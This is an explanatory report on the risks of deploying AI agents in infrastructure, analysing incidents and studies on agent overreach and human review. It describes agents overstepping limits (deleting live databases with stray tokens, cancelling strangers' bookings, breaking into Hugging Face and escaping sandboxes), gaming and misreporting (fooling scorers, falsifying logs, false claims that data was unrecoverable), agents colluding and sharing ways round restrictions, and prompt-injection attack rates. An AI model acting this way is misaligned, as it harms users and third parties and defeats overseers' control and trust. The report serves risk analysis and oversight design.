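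Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view in the same month, for a more technical reason. It warned that there may never be a complete fix like the one for databases, because models don't separate instructions from data. It advised organisations to limit the damage that a fooled model can do, and added that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

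In 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that Claude Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers. No attack had worked in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, and only 2.0 per cent had succeeded within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios, and the success rate on its benchmark had risen to 4.8 per cent. The stronger coding attacker did far better against the same model, succeeding in 91 per cent of attempts without the filter and 18 per cent with it. In both cases, it succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

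PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its results fit the pattern in Anthropic's tests. Models get better at resisting the attacks testers already have, but people then find better ones.

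Companies employ people who sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, and they manage the risk with spending limits and second signatures. They can use the same controls with agents, but an email that fools one copy of a model may well fool all the others.

For infrastructure, this makes it unwise to let the same agent read the open web and control equipment, however well it scores. The pump model at the waterworks needs tomorrow's temperature, but a small conventional program could fetch it from a weather website and pass on a single number, rejecting anything that isn't a temperature between −30 and 50 degrees. Someone who took over the site could not give the model instructions, but they could still supply a false temperature, which the range checks and the tank cut-off would have to handle.

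## What agents have done that nobody asked for

Many of the best-known failures of agents involved no attacker. Someone gave an agent an ordinary task, and it deleted a database, spent money or broke into another company's computers. The cause matters because a remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. An agent that misunderstands a command needs different limits from one that understands the command and uses it to get round an obstacle.

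### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the programming company Replit. Lemkin described what the app should do, and the agent wrote and ran the code. It also had full access to the live database. Lemkin had told it repeatedly not to change anything without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked.

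Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction in the model's input, and no software enforced it. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate the database agents use during development from the live one. The false claim about the rollback could have done as much harm as the deletion, because a more trusting user might have given up on the data.

A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it had trouble with a login. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which relies on a post by the founder, Jer Crane, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume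 held the live database, and the backups seemed to have disappeared with it.

An AI agent deleted a Railway customer's storage volume using an access token that nobody had given it, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway. The agent found the token, which works like a password, in a file on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. On Railway's website, a deletion took effect only after 48 hours and the user could cancel it, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume at once.

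The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Early reports described months of data as lost, but Railway later recovered all of it. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and had not checked. This "confession" got a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model asked about a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may not be accurate. Crane put more of the blame on Railway than on the agent.

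Abdelwahab argues that an agent, unlike a person, works from its own interpretation of a task, which can drift, and tends to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Railway now offers agents a fixed set of tools. An agent can still choose the wrong one, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in saying that this makes it impossible for agents to go rogue. The 48-hour delay is better protection because it works whatever the reason for the deletion.

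### More than the user asked for

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's web agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator had access to his grocery-service account, which had a payment card on file. It bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery and fees, and the eggs arrived. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked for confirmation before it paid.

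A similar misunderstanding at an Australian gym did trivial damage, but it affected a stranger. A man used the open-source software OpenClaw to have an agent book popular classes for him. The agent used the same Claude model as at PocketOS, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026). It found that it could book classes well beyond the normal time limit. The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to the Australian broadcaster ABC, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations and removed the person at the head of the list, which moved its user up to third. When he asked it to undo the change, it reported that it couldn't.

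The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) calls this specification gaming, meaning the agent achieved the stated objective in a way that conflicted with the user's intent. The man had asked only whether something was possible, just as Fowler had asked Operator only to find eggs. An engineer at a waterworks who asks an agent, "Could we lower the chlorine target tonight?" might want it to calculate the answer without changing the target.

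The gym case is well known, but the evidence for it is thin. The incident happened in April but became widely known only in August. By then the man had deleted his post about it, and he declined to talk to the BBC, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The database entry lists two reports, his post and the ABC's, and the directorate relied on the ABC's. Schneier on Security concludes that AI will find and exploit any vulnerability. One case can't support a claim that broad, especially since the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation.

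### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI test that prompted the directorate's advice in July 2026 was a much larger incident, and investigators have documented it far better. That month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation.

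The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Some exercises are impossible because the weakness can't be exploited in the way they require. For 198 of the 898 exercises, no OpenAI model had ever found a solution.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. The agents could install software from an internal server they shared. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers.

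On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise left a request for help on the shared server, and other agents found it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They handed out assignments, warned one another about mistakes and sometimes gave up their own chance of success to try something for the group.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without solving it. But a research paper on ExploitGym describes a check on how an agent obtained the flag, and the agents expected to fail it. Hundreds of them therefore looked for ways to pass off a false solution as a real one. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins left exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, which might show how the scoring worked. By the next afternoon, roughly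 700 agents had joined the attack and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

None of this could have improved their scores. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online. METR found that the agents focused more on how the scorer worked than on stealing answers, because many had already concluded that their exercise had no solution. Hiding the answers better would therefore discourage an agent that is looking for them, but not one that is trying to fool the scorer.

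Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and data on its platform (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI adds that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

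Many of the agents' runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed the activity on its own network only on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face a day later. It had received earlier warnings. One of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for one another in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

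Language models helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion and work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, which supports the case for deploying them in security. But the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the logs because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. A power company under attack could run into the same refusal, so it would need to test its tools on real attack logs beforehand.

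### Why so many agents joined in

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. It found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced them. An agent that cheats without being caught earns the same reward as one that does the work. The agents had also learned to cooperate in exercises designed for teams, and seem to have carried this habit over to exercises they were supposed to do alone.

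The agents also rarely gave up. Of the exercises they discussed on the shared server, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents that spent the most effort on an impossible exercise later tried riskier methods. Utilities also unknowingly give agents impossible tasks, for example when an engineer asks for a reading from a failed sensor.

An agent could set aside its doubts after a message from another agent. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

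A few agents called the attack unethical and left, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals are encouraging, but agents built on the same model made opposite choices in much the same situation. Testers who watched only an agent that refused would have got a very misleading impression of the rest.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them apparently small trials. When agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Even so, investigators at a utility would rely on the same kind of record to find out what an agent had done to a pump. The record should therefore be kept on a computer the agent can't access.

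METR's account of the incident has limits. Three people had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. METR found errors in these agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had misled METR. It also did not investigate whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

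### Other companies, and a German wiki

Several similar disclosures came out within weeks. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, one of which nobody noticed for months. A Meta model broke into an outside company during a cybersecurity test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, left its sandbox to look up answers. The UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had invented online identities to persuade a programmer to approve malicious code.

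In September, four researchers from a group called Collusion described 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made on an obscure German wiki. According to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026), the agents were doing timed research on the web and were supposed to have read-only access. They found a way to post anyway and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to several websites.

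The known damage was slight, mainly a wiki full of unwanted posts. The posts stopped abruptly, so people asked whether OpenAI had found the channel. The researchers could not see the agents' reasoning, so the motives are less certain than in the Hugging Face case.

The wiki case is still one of the more important ones for open-internet access. Reading pages is the mildest form of access, and a company might allow it without much thought. In this case the read-only limit failed, even though the task was ordinary research and involved no hacking.

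Machine compares the wiki with two attacks that people carried out on German substations around the same time. One attack took offline five generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, but the wider electricity supply remained stable. The incidents at Hugging Face and on the wiki are evidence of how agents behave when they meet an obstacle, but nobody has reported that those agents interrupted anyone's power or water.

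### Outages blamed on AI

Outages at Amazon are closer to infrastructure, because so many organisations rely on its cloud business, AWS, but AI's role in them is harder to establish. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's programming agent, Kiro, make some changes. According to The Decoder's account of the report, the newspaper's four sources said that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools.

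Amazon blamed user error. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon said the same could have happened with any tool or with a person typing the commands. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the report of a second outage "entirely false".

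The two accounts of the December outage may both be true. The permissions made the deletion possible, but neither they nor Amazon's statement explain why a tool would delete a working environment in order to change it. Amazon did begin requiring a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution whether a person or an agent makes the change.

A larger dispute followed in March, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon discussed them at a regular meeting, and that it deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes". Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused the outages. It said that only one incident had involved AI tools, and that an engineering team's error had caused that one and Amazon's systems had let the error spread too far.

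But Roytburg also describes inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. If this is the incident Amazon means, the agent failed by giving bad advice, and a person made the change. "User error" would then describe the last step fairly but leave out part of the cause.

Fairly little has been established about Amazon. One service failed in one region after someone set permissions too broadly, and one incident on the shopping site involved an AI tool in some way. It remains a suspicion that AI-written code caused a series of outages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, also wrote about failing infrastructure in November 2026. If outages become more frequent as companies use more AI, that is a reason to investigate, but changes in staff, traffic and equipment over the same period could also be the cause.

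To show that AI is at fault, a company would have to trace a failure to a particular change, establish who or what wrote it, and compare how often agents' changes and people's changes fail. If agents write 80 of every 100 changes to a system and wrote 8 of the 10 that caused outages, they are as error-prone as the staff. If they wrote 8 of the 10 but only 40 of every 100 changes, their changes fail six times as often as the staff's. Someone outside the company who sees only the outages can't tell which is the case.

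### The missing denominator

A list of incidents can show that a failure is possible, and one good example is enough for that, but it can't show how likely the failure is, because nobody records the runs in which nothing went wrong. Twenty deleted databases in 20,000 runs would be a rate of one in 1,000. Twenty in two billion runs would be a rate of one in 100 million, which is a better record than most people with database access have.

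The number of incidents is uncertain. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases under the first one reported, so its entries aren't a count of events. A strange incident, such as the one about a gym, can get worldwide coverage, while a company that restores its data from a backup may never tell anyone. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish as much as it did about Hugging Face. After the wiki posts came to light, OpenAI said it was past time to define standards for when and how to share such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically.

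If developers are compared by their number of incidents, one that looks hard for misconduct and publishes what it finds will also appear worse than one that doesn't look.

A few figures can be expressed as a share of all the agents running. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs. If that means at least 20,000, at most 6 per cent used the message board and at most 3.5 per cent attacked Hugging Face. Most of the others may never have found the board, since nearly all the agents that had been on it for some hours joined the attack. The share that attacked would probably have been higher if more agents had found it.

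In the Princeton reliability study, which tested agents in a lower-stakes setting, one of the most reliable agents broke a rule in about 6 per cent of its tasks. The ExploitGym figure is similar only by coincidence, because issuing a wrong airline refund has little in common with a break-in.

Neither rate applies directly to ordinary use. The agents in the ExploitGym runs were assigned to hack, had no filters to stop them and, in many cases, faced an exercise that could not be solved. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such exercises. Running the model with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

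This is good evidence that the setting matters, but the company reported how much the rate fell without giving the rate that remained. If 4 per cent of agents misbehaved without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,500. A company running 1,000 agents a day on tasks of this kind would have an incident every two or three days. Most companies don't ask their agents to hack anything, so their rate should be lower, though nobody has measured by how much.

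Agents also behave this way in ordinary use, outside tests. When the gym class was full and the PocketOS login didn't work, each agent found a way round the obstacle instead of reporting it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) treats the gym case as a small example of the same overreach that developers were finding in controlled tests. The behaviour is similar, but it isn't known whether the causes are the same, because nobody has published the gym agent's reasoning.

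A utility could estimate, at fairly low cost, how often its agents take actions that nobody requested. It would log every run, check a random sample for such actions, and publish how many runs it checked and how many contained one. If it checked 3,000 runs and found none, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 1,000 with about 95% confidence.

### Are permissions the real problem?

People who defend the use of agents have a ready reply to most of these stories, which is that somebody gave the agent too much access. Amazon says this about Kiro, and Railway says it about PocketOS's token. If they are right, companies can prevent such incidents with controls that they already know how to use. The reply fits some of the cases much better than others:

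| Case | Would narrower permissions have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|
| Replit | Yes. The agent didn't need the right to delete live data. |
| PocketOS | Yes. A token for the test copy alone could not have deleted the live database. |
| Kiro | Yes, on Amazon's account of the cause. |
| Operator | Yes, but without the ability to pay it could not have done any shopping either. |
| Gym booking | Not on the user's side. The gym's software failed to check who was cancelling. |
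| Hugging Face | No. OpenAI had denied the agents internet access, and they got it anyway. |
| German wiki | No. The agents were supposed to be able only to read. |

Where the reply works, it also weakens the case for giving agents more freedom. Amazon's engineers needed the ability to change live systems, and the company presumably trusts them not to delete one for no good reason. If an agent is safe only when it can't delete anything important, its judgement isn't reliable enough for a job that requires that power. The same problem applies to the model that has to be able to open a relief valve.

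The PocketOS case also shows that an agent's real permissions include those of any credentials it can find, since nobody gave it the token for this task. A waterworks that restricts its agent's own account would gain little if an engineer had left the password for the pump controller in a text file on the same computer. An administrator therefore has to search for stray passwords as well as check the agent's settings.

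At the gym, the agent had only an ordinary member's access, and the person it harmed had no control over its settings. Website operators who have relied on customers not to look for flaws will need to fix those flaws, because an agent may find them while doing another task. The directorate therefore advised both developers of online services and users of agents.

The Hugging Face incident is the hardest case for the argument that permissions can keep agents within limits, because permissions restrict an agent only as well as the software that enforces them. OpenAI had set narrow permissions, and its agents got past them by combining several previously unknown flaws. The shared server should never have had a connection to the internet, but OpenAI didn't see the danger in time, even though it has far more security staff than a typical water company.

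A utility can protect equipment such as pumps with hardware as well as software. CISA and its partners prefer one-way transfer, which can use hardware that sends data out of the control network and physically cannot carry anything back. An agent in the office might still delete the reports or order the wrong parts, but it could not reach the pumps through that link.

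## Does human supervision make up the difference?

A one-way link can keep an office agent from controlling the pumps, but a person still has to catch other mistakes, such as an order for the wrong parts. Both sides of the debate rely on this kind of human review. The security agencies want humans to oversee AI in industrial control, and many companies that use agents have staff approve their proposals. If reviewers caught nearly every mistake, even an erratic model might be safe enough.

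Suppose an agent at a water company takes 10,000 actions a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the 200 errors would miss 40. The company could tolerate 40 misfiled invoices but not 40 wrong chlorine targets. At half a minute per action, the review would also take 83 hours a month, or about half of one employee's working time.

To stop an error, a reviewer has to notice it, understand it, have time to act and have a way to stop the system. If each of these conditions is met 90 per cent of the time when the earlier ones are met, the reviewer will stop only about 66 per cent of errors (0.9⁴).

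### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising a machine gets harder as the machine improves. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then faces only the rare, difficult cases, without the practice that routine work used to provide.

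Skilled operators can move a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while beginners tend to overshoot in both directions. Bainbridge notes that this skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manually run plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An engineer just woken by an alarm has to act without that preparation.

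Most people can't keep watch for rare faults. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace human monitoring, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

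Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks, a controller may speed up the pump and keep the pressure normal until the pump reaches its top speed. By the time the operator sees the pressure fall, the leak may be large.

For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. For slower failures, operators could run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general ways of solving problems. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training because its operators get the least practice.

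The paper draws on research into process plants and aircraft cockpits and contains no experiment of its own. Unlike the controllers of 1983, language models can explain a proposal in plain words, which could help a reviewer, but only if the explanation is accurate.

### How people approve agents' actions

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. People with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

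Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and watch the work, stepping in when necessary. This may be right, but a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors the users missed. In 17 per cent of the interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which had little to do with safety.

A more direct test appeared that August in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto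 mode* calls this approval fatigue.

At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the water company's reviewer would stop 27 of the 200 errors and miss 173.

An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Adding human review to the check would have made almost no difference, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. That is about 5 per cent, well below their overall rate.

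The testers weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer responsible for a real waterworks would probably be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify making the automated check its default. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which makes sense only if they have few enough changes to review that they keep paying attention.

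### When the advice is wrong

In medicine, researchers have tested how experts respond to bad advice from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

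When the suggestion was wrong, the share of X-rays that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures don't measure the error rate in a hospital that uses a real product.

Doctors can make the same mistake even when they are free to ignore the language model. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice to one group contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent of physicians in both groups consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. The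 course wasn't enough to prevent this, but the trial can't show how much it helped because all the physicians had taken it.

Warnings about specific cases may work better. In the trial described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice that contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group, which also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case based on three models from different families, scored significantly higher. A waterworks could show its engineers a similar rating, but it would falsely reassure them whenever all the models made the same mistake.

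Some evidence from real consultations is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text, but doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

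Human supervision can also make a good model's results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people did better with AI than alone, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

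These averages cover many kinds of task, and few of those tasks resemble watching for a rare dangerous command. But the averages undermine the assumption that a person and a model together must do at least as well as either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though dividing the work may not have been the cause.

### Who should answer the pager?

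Companies that run online services usually keep an engineer on call to respond when something breaks. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues that AI agents should respond first. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, quotes the proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Agents would investigate each alert, fix what they could, and wake a person only for something "genuinely novel", handing over the evidence they had collected. Tane believes that agents can already do most on-call work, but expects that most teams won't let them.

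Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company already uses its own model in a similar way, with agents that respond first when the process for building and releasing software fails. After each incident, the agent records the cause and the fix in a file, which it reads before the next investigation. This record is more useful for recurring faults than for new ones.

Hochstein agrees that agents will fix many incidents, but worries about the ones they can't. In Hochstein's scenario, which is a prediction rather than a report of an outage, an agent might try anyway and make things worse before anyone wakes up. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while it was still making changes. Hochstein thinks better models may not remove this danger, because their behaviour could become more complex without becoming more human.

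The engineers may also be out of practice. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that people learn how a system fails by dealing with routine incidents. Five engineers who share 100 incidents a year handle 20 each. If agents resolve 90 of those, each engineer handles only two, probably the hardest. Kalache doesn't measure any loss of skill, but the reasoning is the same as Bainbridge's.

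DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) lists three options between an alarm that wakes a person and an agent that does everything: software that restarts a system when it recognises a known fault, an agent that suggests a cause, and an agent that writes a fix for a person to approve. Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, would put an agent on call today but still have an engineer approve its fix. The 22 engineers on his team release half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. An engineer on call at night might therefore have to approve a change to a program that no one on the team has read.

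In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives a reason to keep a human engineer involved. Palcuie says Claude is excellent at searching logs but still confuses correlation with cause. For example, if a server slows down just after an update, an agent may reverse the update when the real cause is a failing disk.

Tane and Hochstein disagree most about whether an agent will hand over in time. Tane's plan requires the agent to recognise a problem it can't solve, and models are still poor at signalling their own failures. Ordinary software could trigger the handover instead, by waking an engineer after ten minutes or two failed fixes and blocking further changes by the agent until the engineer allows them. Anthropic uses a simple rule of this kind in Claude Code, which goes back to asking for approval after its automated check blocks three actions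 in a row or 20 in a session.

With such a rule, Tane's proposal seems reasonable for steps that are easy to undo, such as restarting a server. The engineers would still lose practice, so a company might give them every fifth routine incident, even if the agent could solve it faster.

### When review helps

Review works best when people have few decisions to make. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them before starting work. Users may reject some plans over taste, but they are clearly reading the plans. At the waterworks, an engineer could approve one pumping schedule for the night instead of a new speed every hour, and the range checks could stop any departure from it.

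If a reviewer misses a mistake, it can still be undone when the step is reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, the water company would need to approve 80 of its 10,000 monthly actions, and a reviewer could spend five minutes on each in less than seven hours. A utility's share of irreversible actions may well be higher, because nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data were software work.

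The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks the reviewer to approve sending it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used cases like this to test four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's rules:

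| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The log and the summary of consequences came from software that recorded what the agent had done, without relying on the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the further gain from arranging them better could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all the requests they saw were unsafe. Unsafe requests would be much rarer in real work, so reviewers would have less reason to expect one.

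If a faulty probe at the waterworks reports too little chlorine, the agent might propose a higher dose. An engineer who checks the proposal against the same probe will probably approve it, but testing the water with a hand-held kit can reveal that the probe is wrong.

Supervision is nominal if the engineer has to approve hundreds of requests a day, sees only the agent's summary, has only a few seconds to decide, or can't stop the agent. It is also nominal if managers criticise anyone who slows the work down. The company would then have a record of approval for every action but little protection against harmful ones.

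A utility can test how well its reviewers catch dangerous proposals by occasionally adding a fake one to the queue, with software that prevents it from taking effect. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often, so these tests should be rare, and the staff should learn afterwards which proposals were fake. If the reviewers stop 15 out of 100 fake proposals, the company should use a catch rate of 15 per cent in its safety calculations, even if its procedures assume 80 per cent.

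## Does commercial pressure decide when systems are released?

A water company whose reviewers catch only 15 of 100 fake proposals can postpone deploying its agent until they improve. The agent's developer made a similar decision earlier, when it judged the model ready to sell. Critics say that competition determines when models are released, regardless of test results. Developers reply that they release models when they are safe enough, and they can point to some they held back.

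### What a developer gains by waiting

Suppose a developer has a finished model and can either release it now or spend three more months testing and repairing it. Releasing it now carries a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure, which the extra work would reduce to 5 per cent. But there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival will release a similar model in the meantime, and being first is worth $1 billion.

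A developer that considers only its own money will wait only if

*d* × *L* > *q* × *V*

where *d* is the drop in the probability of failure, *L* is the loss the developer itself would bear, *q* is the chance that a rival gets there first, and *V* is the value of being first. In millions of dollars, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 1,000, or 300.

A failure would cause $3,000 million of damage. If the developer bears only $500 million of that, in refunds, lost customers and legal costs, the left-hand side is 0.15 × 500, or 75. This is less than 300, so the developer releases the model. If it had to bear the whole loss, the left-hand side would be 450, and it would wait. The developer waits once its share of the loss passes $2,000 million, or two thirds of the damage.

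The developer has the same test results and the same opinion of the risk in both cases. Only the division of the loss differs, so a company can release a model too early without anyone there being careless or dishonest.

An early release can also be reasonable. If three more months would reduce the risk of failure by only one percentage point, even a developer that bore the whole loss would release the model, because the delay would cost 300 and reduce the expected loss by 30.

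The model leaves out what customers gain from an earlier release and what the developer learns from it, which is the main argument for releasing language models gradually. It also assumes that the developer knows the figures, but nobody can say exactly how many faults another three months would reveal, and a manager with a launch date to meet may be tempted to guess low.

### Released in a hurry

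Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within days, users reported getting insults from Bing Chat, or repeated claims that the year was 2022. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, it produced declarations of love and messages urging him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft set a limit of five questions per conversation, because long conversations could confuse the model.

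Later reports gave evidence of haste. *The New York Times* reported that a Microsoft executive had written to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving so fast without training the model further.

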